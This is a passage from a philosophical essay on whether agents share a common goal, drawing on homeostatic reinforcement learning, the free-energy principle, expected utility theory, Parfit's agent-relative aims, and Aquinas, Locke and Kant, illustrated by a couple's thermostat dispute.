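An electrode is an unnatural way to reward an animal, though. It may activate the same cells that normally respond when a hungry rat eats. If so, the experiment would not show what usually activates those cells. It does show that the brain's reward system can be active when no need is being relieved, so a theory of reinforcement has to describe that system as well as the body's needs.

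Some psychologists protected the idea by adding drives. Harlow himself spoke of a manipulation drive, and others proposed drives to explore or to satisfy curiosity. If the only evidence for a manipulation drive is that monkeys manipulate things, it explains the puzzle-solving no better than saying that the monkeys wanted to do it. Hull had required each of his terms to be linked both to something the experimenter could vary, such as hours without water, and to something measurable, such as running speed. A manipulation drive could meet this standard if, for example, monkeys that had gone longer without anything to handle worked harder at the puzzle. But a theory that includes a manipulation drive no longer traces all behaviour to a short list of bodily needs.

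### Reward as movement towards a set point

Drive reduction has since returned in mathematical form. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) combined theories of homeostasis and reinforcement learning. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps variables such as temperature and blood glucose close to certain values, called set points. In reinforcement learning, an animal or a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Theories of reinforcement learning had usually not explained where the reward comes from, but Keramati and Gutkin defined it in terms of the set points.

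They represent the state of the body as a list of variables, h₁, h₂ and so on, each with a set point marked by a star. Drive is the distance between the two:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The reward for an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it. The reward is positive if the outcome brings the body closer to its set points and negative, or a punishment, if it takes the body further away.

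The exponents n and m control how steeply drive rises with distance. With n = 4 and m = 2, drive for a single variable is the square of the distance. If an animal 10 units short of food eats one unit, its drive falls from 100 to 81, for a reward of 19. If it is only 2 units short, eating one unit lowers its drive from 4 to 1, for a reward of 3. Food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal, as experiments with rats confirm. If the animal that is 2 units short of food is also 3 units short of water, eating one unit of food lowers its drive only from about 9.85 to 9.06, so thirst reduces the reward from 3 to about 0.8. Keramati and Gutkin connect this with evidence that a strong need suppresses interest in other things, as hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

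The theory also has to show that an animal seeking such rewards would keep its body stable. Suppose it adds up all its rewards and gives them equal weight. Each reward is one drive level minus the next, so the levels in between cancel out, and the total depends only on where the animal starts and finishes. A route that nearly kills it scores as well as a safe one. But suppose it discounts the future, multiplying each reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step it has to wait. The total is then

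D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the drive at the start, D₁ the drive one step later, and so on. The starting drive is fixed, so the only way to get more reward is to make the weighted sum of later drives smaller. An animal that discounts the future and maximises reward will therefore also keep its body as near to its set points as it can, with more weight on the near future.

This version can explain some behaviour that was hard to explain with Hull's. Animals often act before a need arises, which seems to disturb a body already in balance. In one experiment, rats received a distinctive signal each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the signal without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to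 warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals learned the same response, because a little warming beforehand prevents a larger deviation later.

Keramati and Gutkin explain the appeal of saccharin as the result of a mistaken estimate. Digestion is slow, so the brain estimates from taste and smell how much a food will reduce a need, and rewards the animal at once. Saccharin tastes as if it contained calories, so the estimate is too high. The same idea explains why food injected into a vein relieves hunger without rewarding the animal. It also fits an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but showed no interest in one that delivered the same amount to the stomach.

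The explanation works best if evolution fixed the estimate of how nourishing a taste is. If animals learn this from experience, rats that drank saccharin for 165 days should have learned that it contains nothing they need. Overeating is a bigger problem for the theory. To model animals that keep eating rich food when they are no longer hungry, Keramati and Gutkin add a term to the reward that does not depend on drive, so some of the reward in their model is not drive reduction. The theory also does not explain why Harlow's monkeys undid latches, since doing so does not restore glucose, temperature, blood concentration or any similar variable.

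The theory does make predictions that could turn out to be false. Suppose an animal presses a lever for 1 gram of food at a time, and the experimenter reduces this to 0.125 grams. Older set-point models predict that the animal will go straight from a slow, steady rate of pressing to a faster one. Keramati and Gutkin's model predicts a brief burst of pressing in between, as the animal discovers the change and makes up the shortfall.

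Researchers continue to develop the theory. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies it to salt, whose taste affects dopamine signals differently depending on whether the animal lacks sodium. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* adds an account of how the brain adjusts learned values to suit the body's present state, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* extends the theory to feeding over long periods. In 2025 Naoto Yoshida, Henning Sprekeler and Boris Gutkin proposed the theory as a general framework for motivated behaviour in living things, with possible uses in robots. It is a much better candidate for a common mechanism than Hull's theory was.

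### One formula for Ann and Ben

Suppose the candidate is correct and the same formula governs Ann and Ben. Their bodies both hold a core temperature near 37 °C, so to apply the formula to their quarrel we have to treat each person's preferred room temperature as the set point, 18 °C for Ann and 24 °C for Ben. If we use one variable and set both exponents to 1, drive is the absolute difference between the room's temperature and that set point.

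| Room temperature | Ann's drive | Ben's drive |
|---|---|---|
| 18 °C | 0 | 6 |
| 21 °C | 3 | 3 |
| 22 °C | 4 | 2 |
| 24 °C | 6 | 0 |

At 21 °C, Ann and Ben each have a drive of 3. If the room warms to 22 °C, Ann's reward is 3 − 4 = −1 and Ben's is 3 − 2 = +1. If both learn from these rewards in the same way, she will learn to turn the dial down and he will learn to turn it up.

The formula Ann and Ben share does not favour a compromise, because their drives add up to 6 at every temperature between 18 and 24 °C. If the distances are squared, the midpoint comes out best, with a total of 18 at 21 °C compared with 20 at 22 °C. Even then, each person's reward depends only on their own drive, so according to the formula neither gains anything from a lower total.

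### Preferences as expectations

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle is a more ambitious theory that covers every living thing, with or without a brain. It starts from the fact that an organism can survive in only a small range of the states it could be in. A fish spends nearly all its life in water, so being on a riverbank is an improbable state for it. The theory measures improbability by "surprise", the negative natural logarithm of a state's probability. A state the organism occupies half the time has a surprise of about 0.7, and one it occupies a thousandth of the time has a surprise of about 6.9. The theory therefore treats staying alive as keeping surprise low.

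An organism usually cannot calculate this surprise, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. According to Friston, it instead reduces free energy, which it can calculate and which is never smaller than the surprise. If Ann's brain predicts a room at 18 °C and her skin registers 24 °C, she can reduce free energy by revising the prediction, which is perception, or by turning down the heating until the prediction comes true, which is action.

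If Ann's brain revised every prediction to match the evidence, she would conclude that the room was at 24 °C and leave the dial alone. Some predictions therefore have to stay fixed when the senses contradict them, so that the organism changes the world to fit them. These fixed predictions play the role that desires play in other theories. "Ann wants 18 °C" means that her brain gives that temperature a high probability and that she acts to bring it about. "Expect" has a technical meaning here, so a patient with a fever may be sure that she will have a bad night while her body still treats health as the expected state.

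Keramati and Gutkin propose that surprise and drive are the same quantity, with the probability of a state proportional to e^(−D). With the drives in the table, 18 °C in Ann's model and 24 °C in Ben's are each about twenty times as probable as 21 °C, since e³ is about 20. Even if both minimise surprise, they turn the dial in opposite directions.

Critics pointed out that if organisms want to avoid surprise, they should stay in a dark, quiet room, where nothing unexpected would happen. Real animals explore and play, and Harlow's monkeys spent hours on a puzzle. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that surprise is relative to what a creature expects. A human's model predicts meals, movement and company, so being hungry and alone after a day in the dark is an improbable state for a human. Only an animal that had evolved to live in dark rooms would find one unsurprising.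 Later versions of the theory add that organisms also act to gain information, so someone in a dark room has a reason to look for the light switch.

The reply removes the absurd prediction, but the explanation then depends entirely on the organism's expectations. A hermit minimises surprise by staying in his cave because he expects solitude, and an explorer does so by leaving home because she expects adventure. Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone objected in 2020 that defenders who can add whatever expectation the behaviour seems to require are no longer explaining it. Friston accepts that nobody can falsify the principle itself. He compares it to the principle of least action in physics, and holds that experiments can test particular models that use it. This is a fair defence of the research, provided the modellers specify the expectations before they look at the behaviour. It also means that the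 principle alone does not predict what any organism will try to do.

Programs based on this theory raise the same issue. In 2025 Conor Heins and his colleagues presented AXIOM, which learns simple video games and chooses its moves by combining expected reward with expected information gain. The information term leads it to explore, but it aims for particular outcomes only because each game awards points for them.

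Evolution and learning do for animals what the games do for AXIOM. Keramati and Gutkin treat the set points as parameters that evolution can adjust, and different species need different values. Humans share many of these values, so they need much the same food, water and warmth. But if two equally hungry people have only one loaf, eating it lowers the drive only of the person who eats it. And where set points differ, as in the shared room, someone who knew every equation would still need to know that Ann's set point is 18 to predict which way she will turn the dial.

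## Maximising utility as a supposed common goal

Economists and decision theorists say that every rational agent maximises utility. If Ann, Ben and a chess player all do this, they may seem to be after the same thing, with Ann seeking it in a cool room, Ben in a warm room and the chess player in checkmate. Whether they are depends on what utility is. The usual definition comes from a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s.

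### From preferences to numbers

The theorem concerns choices between lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern set out four axioms for an agent's preferences. Completeness requires that, of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if Ann likes 18 °C at least as much as 21 °C, and 21 °C at least as much as 24 °C, she likes 18 °C at least as much as 24 °C. Continuity requires that if she ranks 21 °C between the other two, she likes some gamble between 18 °C and 24 °C exactly as much as 21 °C for certain. Independence requires that if she likes 18 °C at least as much as 21 °C, she also likes a half chance of 18 °C at least as much as a half chance of 21 °C, provided both gambles offer the same thing for the other half.

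The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains why many people accept these conditions. Someone who violates transitivity might swap A for B and B for C, then pay to swap C for A, which leaves him with A again but less money. Continuity seems to hold even when the bad outcome is death. Many people say they would accept no risk of dying for $10, but the same people would take the small risk of crossing a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped.

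If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

expected utility = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …

where p₁ is the probability of the first outcome, u₁ is its utility, and so on. The converse also holds, so the axioms are both necessary and sufficient, as Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, note in their formal treatment of the result.

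If a utility function u represents an agent's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other kind of function does. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* compares this with temperature, which we can measure in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The zero and the size of the unit are conventional, but how one difference compares with another is the same on every scale.

Real people often violate independence. In a problem that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s, somebody draws one of a hundred numbered tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 whatever the ticket and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Many people take the certain $2,400. The second choice is between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, with nothing on the rest, and many people choose the chance of $2,500. The two choices differ only in what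 both options pay on the same 66 tickets. Under independence that should make no difference, and no utility function for sums of money fits both answers.

One can rescue the theory by describing the outcomes more finely. Winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 brings regret, so perhaps it is a different outcome from simply winning nothing. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one could explain away any violation in this way. Some philosophers therefore restrict which differences between outcomes an agent may reasonably care about, in which case some people do not maximise expected utility. Others accept that the theory fits everyone and use it to organise their descriptions of what people believe and want. On this second view, "everyone maximises utility" is true whatever people do, which is the same weakness that "everyone acts on some desire" has.

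### Ann's numbers and Ben's

Suppose, though, that Ann and Ben both satisfy the axioms. Since we can choose the zero and the unit of each scale, we can give each person's favourite temperature a utility of 1 and their least favourite a utility of 0. Ann's favourite is 18 °C and her least favourite is 24 °C. To place 21 °C on her scale, we offer her a choice between 21 °C for certain and a gamble between 18 °C and 24 °C, and vary the odds until she doesn't mind which she gets. If this happens at a 60% chance of 18 °C and a 40% chance of 24 °C, her utility for 21 °C is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

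Ben is indifferent between 21 °C for certain and a 70% chance of 24 °C and a 30% chance of 18 °C. His utility for 21 °C is therefore 0.7.

| Room temperature | Ann's utility | Ben's utility | Sum | Sum with Ann's scale × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 °C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 21 °C | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| 24 °C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both of them maximise utility, but they rank the three temperatures in opposite orders. The axioms allow this. If we take any agent that satisfies them and reverse all its preferences, the new agent satisfies them too. Its utility function is the old one multiplied by −1, so it likes least whatever the first agent likes best.

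Maximising total utility does not provide a shared goal, because which temperature has the highest total depends on the units chosen for each person's utilities. In the fourth column, 21 °C has the highest total, with 1.3 against 1 for either extreme. But multiplying Ann's utilities by ten gives 10, 6 and 0, which represent her preferences just as well, since she still ranks the temperatures in the same order and is still indifferent at the same odds. The total is now highest at 18 °C. Any factor above 1.75 has this effect, while any positive factor below 0.5 makes the total highest at 24 °C.

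Making everybody's scale run from 0 to 1 assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally to everyone, and it makes the total depend on options that nobody would pick. Suppose the heating might also fail and leave the room at 5 °C, which both of them would hate most. Ann dreads this so much that 24 °C for certain is only as good to her as a 90% chance of 18 and a 10% chance of 5. Ben finds 18 °C nearly as bad as 5, so having it for certain is only as good to him as a 20% chance of 24 and an 80% chance of 5. With 5 °C as the new zero, the totals are 1.2 for 18 °C, 1.72 for 21 and 1.9 for 24. The highest total is now at 24 °C, although neither has changed their mind about the original three temperatures.

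The difficulty arises even when people agree. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people rank three holiday destinations in the same order, with Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam third, and accept the same gambles between them. One might still be delighted to visit Cardiff, while the other might consider it only the least bad of the three. Their choices between these trips would not reveal the difference.

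### What the numbers measure

We built Ann's utility function by asking her only about temperatures and gambles on temperatures, then finding numbers that fit her answers. She never chose utility itself. Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked that they had practically defined utility as the thing whose expected value one may legitimately calculate. On the representational reading, which is common among economists, utility is only a set of numbers that fits a person's preferences. The number for 18 °C is the highest because Ann prefers 18 °C, so it cannot also be her reason for preferring it.

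Utility in this sense cannot be a common drive. If Ann wanted utility itself, we could please her by multiplying her utility scale by ten. "Ann maximises utility" means only that her preferences are consistent enough for us to represent them with numbers, which is also true of people who avoid pleasure or sacrifice themselves for others. A monk who prefers a hard bed to a soft one has a higher utility for the hard bed.

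Others think the numbers describe something in the agent's mind. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, which is mainly about degrees of belief, contrasts this view, realism, with constructivism, which holds that an agent's preferences explain the numbers we assign. Realists hold that the numbers represent psychological states that help cause the preferences. A realist about utility would say that Ann's 0.6 represents how much she wants 21 °C compared with 18 °C and 24 °C, and that the strength of this desire partly explains which gambles she accepts.

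Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, reports that philosophers typically favour realism. He argues that realism is better for describing how people choose, but that we need the representational reading to ask how they should choose. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, is closer to the economists' view. She thinks that even people who want to explain choices in everyday psychological terms should understand preference behaviourally. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, deny that representation theorems can establish what an agent's utilities are.

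A realist can reply that if one set of numbers predicted Ann's choices in hundreds of new gambles, it would be a strange coincidence for nothing in her mind to correspond to them. This seems a good reason to think desires have strengths. But if stronger desires tend to win out in both Ann and Ben, the two people share only a mechanism, as they would if the same formula determined their set points.

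Realism implies a common drive only if utility measures some further thing that every agent wants, such as the pleasure it expects. That assumption is psychological hedonism again, and the theorem does not support it. Ann would accept the same gambles if she wanted the room cool to keep some houseplants from wilting.

Realism might, however, make the total meaningful. If we could measure the strengths of two people's desires on one scale, there would be a fact about whether Ann wants 18 °C more than Ben wants 24 °C, and we could no longer multiply her numbers by ten at will. But neither of them would need to care about the total, although they might still bargain and settle on 21 °C.

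### The same tastes in everyone

The theorem doesn't specify what an agent's utility function contains. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that it contains much the same things for everyone. The title is a Latin saying that there is no arguing about tastes, which economists had usually understood to mean that tastes differ and that explanation stops there. Stigler and Becker suggested that people don't argue over tastes, just as they don't argue over the Rocky Mountains, because both are there for everyone and will still be there next year. In their view, tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people".

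Stigler and Becker argued that two people can have the same tastes even if one spends her evenings at concerts and the other spends his in the pub. In their account, people ultimately want "commodities", such as the appreciation of music, rather than the goods they buy. Each household produces these commodities for itself out of goods, time and skill. A commodity has no market price, but it has a "shadow price", the cost of producing one more unit. People with the same tastes will consume different amounts of a commodity if their shadow prices differ.

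Suppose a novice gets one unit of appreciation from an hour of Mozart and an experienced listener gets three. The experienced listener needs a third as much time for each unit, so if an hour is worth the same to both, she consumes more appreciation. Her past listening has built up what Stigler and Becker called consumption capital. On their view, she had a taste for appreciation from the start and has become better at satisfying it, whereas on the traditional view she has acquired a taste for Mozart.

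Heroin works the other way round, because using it reduces a person's capacity to produce euphoria. Suppose a new user needs one dose for each unit of euphoria and consumes ten units a month. Later, each unit takes two doses. Because euphoria now requires more heroin, he cuts back to eight units, which take sixteen doses. He uses more heroin and gets less euphoria, even though his tastes haven't changed.

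Perhaps Ann and Ben, who quarrel over the thermostat, have the same taste for bodily comfort, and temperature is only an input to it. Ann grew up in a draughty house and needs only 18 °C to be comfortable, while Ben, whose joints ache in the cold, needs 24 °C. If this is true, it is useful because it suggests trying other inputs. An electric blanket might make Ben comfortable at 18 °C, and he would then have no reason to touch the dial.

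But suppose he has the blanket, agrees that his joints feel fine, and turns the heating up anyway. A defender of the thesis could say that he is producing something else, perhaps the feeling of being at home. Mises Daily's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, an article about the thesis, gives the example of someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year. Most of us would say that his tastes had changed. The defender can say that he always wanted variety, or that he has become more skilled at enjoying vanilla. Nobody can buy these commodities or observe them directly, so the defender can always propose another.

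Stigler and Becker partly anticipated this. They granted that the commodity they called style "sounds somewhat circular", since people seem to choose new things because they are new. They also described their hypothesis as trivial in one respect, because it only recommends applying standard economic logic as widely as possible. They defended it as a research policy, because an economist who attributes a puzzling difference to tastes can stop looking for an explanation, while one who attributes it to costs has to accept constraints, such as that people consume less of a commodity when its cost rises. They predicted, for example, that a tax on a harmfully addictive good would reduce addicts' use of it relatively little, while a tax on a beneficially addictive one would reduce use a lot.

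The policy is reasonable, and predictions like this can turn out to be wrong. But most of them require only that each person's tastes stay constant over time. The listener would still grow to love Mozart more, and the user would still take rising doses, even if the two had cared about quite different things from birth. The case for a common drive depends on their tastes being the same, and Stigler and Becker offered less support for that claim. They said they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

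Even if Stigler and Becker were right about tastes, people would not share a goal. Ann and Ben each want their own comfort, and with one dial and no blanket, more comfort for her means less for him. The conflict is sharper in Stigler and Becker's account of fashion. They thought people buy fashionable things to gain social distinction, which is scarce, so one person's gain is generally a loss for others. When some people dress better, the rest lose standing and have to spend more to recover it. They therefore expected a person's spending on distinction to rise more when everyone's income goes up than when only that person's does.

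## Why a shared meta-level desire does not produce shared goals

Ann and Ben could share any of the motives considered so far (satisfaction, relief from need, utility or comfort) and still turn the dial in opposite directions. Choosing a different motive would not remove the difficulty if each agent still had that motive on its own behalf, because the difficulty is partly one of logic.

### From every agent to one state of affairs

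Two claims are easy to confuse:

(1) For every agent, there is some state of affairs that it wants.

(2) There is some state of affairs that every agent wants.

Let W(a, s) mean that agent a wants state of affairs s. Logicians write ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is at least one", so the claims become:

(1) ∀a ∃s W(a, s)

(2) ∃s ∀a W(a, s)

The two formulas have the same parts in a different order. Formula (1) requires only that each agent want something, and what it wants can differ from agent to agent. Formula (2) requires a single state of affairs that every agent wants. Similarly, every passenger on a full train has a seat, but they don't all have the same one.

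To show that (2) does not follow from (1), we need only one situation in which (1) is true and (2) is false. Suppose Ann and Ben are the only agents. Ann's only desire is for a room at 18 °C, and Ben's is for a room at 24 °C. Each wants something, but there is nothing they both want.

The claim that everyone wants satisfaction is more specific than (1), because it names what each agent wants. Let F(a) be the state of affairs in which all of a's other desires are fulfilled. The claim is then:

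(3) ∀a W(a, F(a))

F(a) varies with a, just as "a's birthday" does, although the shared letter F may make this look closer to (2). Currently, F(Ann) requires a room at 18 °C and F(Ben) requires one at 24 °C. F by itself is not a state of affairs that anyone could bring about, because it does not specify whose desires it concerns.

The agents would have a goal in common if each wanted *every* agent's desires fulfilled, but this premise attributes goodwill to all of them, and nothing in (3) supports it. Nor would it settle the quarrel over the thermostat, because F(Ann) and F(Ben) cannot both come about. Ann and Ben would still have to decide how much each person's fulfilment counts, which their utility functions alone do not determine. Goodwill might even reverse the quarrel, since Ann would turn the dial up and Ben would turn it down if each cared more about the other's comfort than their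 own.

Claim (2) could still be true. Ann and Ben both want their daughter to recover, and perhaps there is something that every agent wants. But to show this, we would have to find out what agents want. We cannot infer it from the fact that each agent wants its own desires fulfilled.

### The word "my"

An indexical desire is one whose object depends on who has it. An example is the desire that *my* wants be satisfied, which is about Ann's wants when Ann has it. The name comes from indexicals, words such as "I", "my" and "here", whose reference changes with the speaker.

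Philosophers have worked out the distinction most carefully for reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* traces one version to Thomas Nagel and illustrates it with a phone call. Suppose I have a reason to phone a friend because the call would make her happy. Perhaps what matters is only that *someone* would be happy, in which case I would have just as much reason to phone a stranger who would enjoy the call equally. Or perhaps it matters that she is *my* friend. The two principles behind these reasons are:

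If an act will make someone happy, then p has a reason to promote it.

If an act will make p's friend happy, then p has a reason to promote it.

Both principles apply to every person p. But in the second, p also appears in the condition, so we can't tell which acts the principle favours until we know who p is. Philip Pettit put the same idea in terms of grammar. He said that some reasons cannot be fully stated without a pronoun that refers back to the person who has them. For example, a man can have a reason to do something because *he* promised to, or because it would benefit *his* children.

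An indexical desire need not be selfish. Two mothers who each want "my child to win the prize" may both be devoted parents, but their goals conflict because each wants a different child to win.

The "my" in Ann's desire may be only a matter of wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone might think there are no special indexical facts. If MR has a beer in front of him at 6:13 p.m. on January 17, 2005, then "a beer now would make me happy" and "a beer at that time would make MR happy" may be two ways of stating one fact. Similarly, we could replace "my" with Ann's name and say that she wants Ann's wants to be satisfied.

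This describes a state of affairs that other people could want too. If Ben also wanted Ann's wants satisfied above everything else, he would set the dial to 18 °C, and they would have a common goal. But it is no longer plausible that everyone has this desire, since most people have never heard of Ann. The desire could plausibly be universal only when it is stated with the pronoun, and then it does not give agents a common goal.

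### Common aims and different aims

Parfit (1984) made a similar distinction between theories about what people should aim at. A theory is agent-neutral if it gives all agents common aims, and agent-relative if it gives different agents different aims. On an agent-neutral theory that counts deception as bad, everyone should aim for there to be less deception. On a more familiar, agent-relative view, each person should aim not to deceive others himself. These views conflict when a person could prevent five lies by telling one. The agent-neutral theory favours telling it, at least if nothing else is at stake, and the agent-relative view forbids it. If Mary and John both hold the agent-relative view, they agree completely about deception but still have different aims, because each aims only to avoid lying himself or herself.

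The theory most like a universal desire for one's own satisfaction is what Parfit called the Self-interest Theory. It gives each person the aim that his or her own life go as well as possible. To show what can happen when everyone follows it, he used the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the police question two people separately about a joint crime. If we call them Rosa and Max, the outcomes are:

| | Max confesses | Max stays silent |
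|---|---|---|
| Rosa confesses | 10 years each | Rosa goes free, Max gets 12 years |
| Rosa stays silent | Rosa gets 12 years, Max goes free | 2 years each |

Confessing saves Rosa 2 years whatever Max does. She gets 10 years instead of 12 if he confesses, and goes free instead of serving 2 if he stays silent. The same is true for Max. If each does what is individually better, both confess and serve 10 years, when they could both have stayed silent and served 2.

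Now suppose that Rosa and Max both want to minimize the total number of years they spend in prison. The total is 20 if both confess, 12 if one does and 4 if neither does. Each prisoner lowers the total by eight years by staying silent, whatever the other does, so both stay silent and go home after two years. The sentences are the same as before, but the outcome is different because a common aim has replaced two indexical ones.

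A common aim still does not guarantee the best result. In another of Parfit's examples, two people rank all the outcomes in the same order, and each chooses one of three acts. The result is best if one chooses act 2 and the other act 3, second-best if both choose act 2, third-best if both choose act 1, and bad otherwise. If both have chosen act 1, neither can improve the result by switching alone, so they may keep choosing it. They could solve this coordination problem by talking to each other. Talking would help Rosa and Max much less, because each would still gain by breaking any promise to stay silent.

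### Whether one thing is best for everyone

Even if the desire for happiness is indexical, everyone might find happiness in the same thing. The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas thought so. In *Whether all men have the same last end?*, he considers the objection that a person's last end rules their whole life, so if everyone had the same last end, they should all have the same pursuits, which they do not. He replies that everyone aims at fulfilment in general, but their pursuits differ because they look for it in different things.

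Aquinas compared this with taste. Everyone finds sweet things pleasant, but some people like the sweetness of wine most and others prefer honey. In his view, the best sweet thing is the one that most pleases the person with the best taste, and likewise the most complete good is the one that a person with well-ordered affections wants as a last end. Someone who devotes his life to riches therefore has the same general aim as everyone else but is mistaken about what would fulfil it. Aquinas said this even of sinners, who on his account still seek the last end, but in the wrong things.

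In an earlier work, *Scriptum super Sententiis* (translated by Sydney Penner, 2010), Aquinas considered the objection that not everyone wants happiness, because happiness is the vision of God and many people do not want the vision of God. He agreed that happiness is the vision of God, but answered that the conclusion does not follow, because someone can want something sweet without wanting honey. Similarly, a traveller who wants to take the fastest train may not want to take the 9:15 if she doesn't know that it is the fastest. So even if one thing would fulfil everybody, we could not infer that everybody wants it.

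Suppose, though, that people saw their mistake and all wanted what Aquinas thought best. Each would still want his or her own happiness, since Aquinas held that happiness consists in *attaining* God through knowledge and love. But they would have no reason to compete, because one person's knowledge of God does not use up anything another person needs. This harmony would depend on the kind of thing they wanted. If the best thing were a particular piece of land, agreeing on it would give them all a reason to compete.

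Aquinas also needed a reason to think that one object is best. We can use the person with the best taste to identify the best sweet thing only if we can recognise good taste without already knowing what someone who has it prefers. Aquinas took his reason from theology, holding that everything comes from God and is naturally inclined towards the good, and that rational creatures can reach God himself. Someone who rejects these premises can still accept that everyone wants fulfilment, but Aquinas gives them no reason to think that the lover of riches is mistaken.

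Locke used the same comparison to argue that "men may choose different things, and yet all choose right". He thought riches or glory could no more please everyone than cheese or lobsters, which some people love and others find nauseating. Ancient philosophers had asked whether the highest good lay in riches, bodily pleasure, virtue or contemplation, and Locke thought they might as well have argued over whether apples, plums or nuts taste best.

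Locke thought that people could make mistakes about their own happiness. He approved of a physician who told a patient with sore eyes that wine was good for him if he enjoyed drinking more than seeing, and bad if he enjoyed seeing more. The patient may be wrong about what wine will do to his eyes, or about how much he will miss his sight. But if he is right about both and still prefers the wine, he has made no mistake for the physician to correct.

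Locke's comparison of people to bees and beetles applies only if people have nothing to hope for after death. He believed that they do have something to hope for, and that the pleasures of heaven would suit everyone. On his view, as on Aquinas's, someone who gives up heaven for riches is therefore making a grave mistake. Both men believed that one thing would make everybody happy, but they based this on their beliefs about God and the afterlife. The desire for happiness alone is equally compatible with people pursuing different things, as the bees and beetles do.

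### Kant's objection to happiness as a guide

Immanuel Kant accepted much of what a defender of a common drive might claim. In *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he wrote that every finite rational being necessarily wishes to be happy, because it has needs. He also thought that when people act for pleasure, the pleasure is always of the same kind and varies only in amount. This is how a man can weigh a fine speech against his dinner and leave halfway through. Someone who wants only enjoyment does not care whether it comes from a book or a meal, just as someone who wants money to spend does not care whether the gold was dug from a mountain or washed out of sand.

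But Kant denied that this universal wish could supply a law for everyone. He called happiness "only a general name" for whatever moves each person, and said that it "determines nothing specifically". What makes someone happy depends on their own feelings of pleasure and pain, which change as their needs change. Reason can tell people how to get what they want. It can tell someone who wants bread how to build a mill, for example, but that is no use to someone who doesn't want bread.

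Kant thought that even if everyone agreed about what gives them pleasure and pain, and about how to get the one and avoid the other, their agreement would not yield a law. It would be contingent on how people happened to feel, whereas a law must hold necessarily for every rational being.

How much this matters depends on what we want a common drive to do. Ann and Ben only happen to share the wish that their daughter recover, but that wish still leads them both to take her to the doctor. If we only want people to cooperate, contingent agreement may be enough. But a philosopher who wants principles that bind every possible agent needs more, since an agent with different feelings would have no reason to follow principles based on that agreement.

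Kant also pointed out that agreement can cause conflict. Francis I of France and the Emperor Charles V both claimed Milan, and Kant repeated a remark attributed to Francis: "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also". The joke depends on an indexical, because each man wanted Milan for himself. They could state their desires in the same words and still go to war over the city. Kant accepted that people's private aims sometimes fit together, but he thought this happened by accident and had too many exceptions to provide a law.

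### Same desires and rival desires

It is natural to assume that people who want the same thing will get along and that people who want different things will not. Francis and Charles are a counterexample to the first half of this assumption, and Locke's insects are a counterexample to the second. There are four possibilities:

| | Both can get what they want | Only one can get what they want |
|---|---|---|
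| **They want the same thing** | Ann and Ben both want their daughter to recover. | Francis and Charles both want Milan. |
| **They want different things** | A bee wants flowers and a beetle wants other food. | Ann wants the room at 18 °C and Ben wants it at 24 °C. |

In this table, "the same thing" has its everyday meaning, in which two people want the same thing if they would both point to it. If we count desires as the same only when the same states of affairs would fulfil them, Francis and Charles belong in the bottom row with Ann and Ben. The top right cell is then empty, because any outcome that fulfilled one person's desire would also fulfil the other's.

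People who want the same outcome can still oppose each other if they have different beliefs. Suppose Ann and Ben's daughter is ill, and a surgeon offers to operate. Ann thinks the operation will cure their daughter, and Ben thinks it will kill her. They may argue bitterly about whether to go ahead, although both want her to recover.

Which column a pair belongs in also depends on their circumstances. If Ann and Ben move to a house with two bedrooms and two thermostats, they can each have the temperature they want without either changing their mind. Circumstances can also create conflict, as in Parfit's example of fishermen. When fish are plentiful, each can catch what he wants without harming the rest. Once they have overfished the sea, it can be better for each to try to catch more, but worse for each if they all do. The fishermen's desires need not have changed. To predict whether agents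 will conflict, we need to know what they want, how much of it there is, and what they believe.

### Wanting to do what is right

The desire to do what is right may be a better candidate for a shared goal. Many people have it, and "what is right" does not seem to vary with the speaker the way "what I want" does. But people with this desire still campaign for opposing parties and fight on both sides of wars.

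The phrase can describe two different desires, which philosophers distinguish with the Latin terms *de dicto* and *de re*. Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, explains them with W. V. Quine's example of someone who says "I want a sloop" (a kind of sailing boat). On the de dicto reading, the speaker wants some sloop or other, while on the de re reading, there is a particular sloop that the speaker wants. The two readings differ in logical order, as (1) and (2) do.

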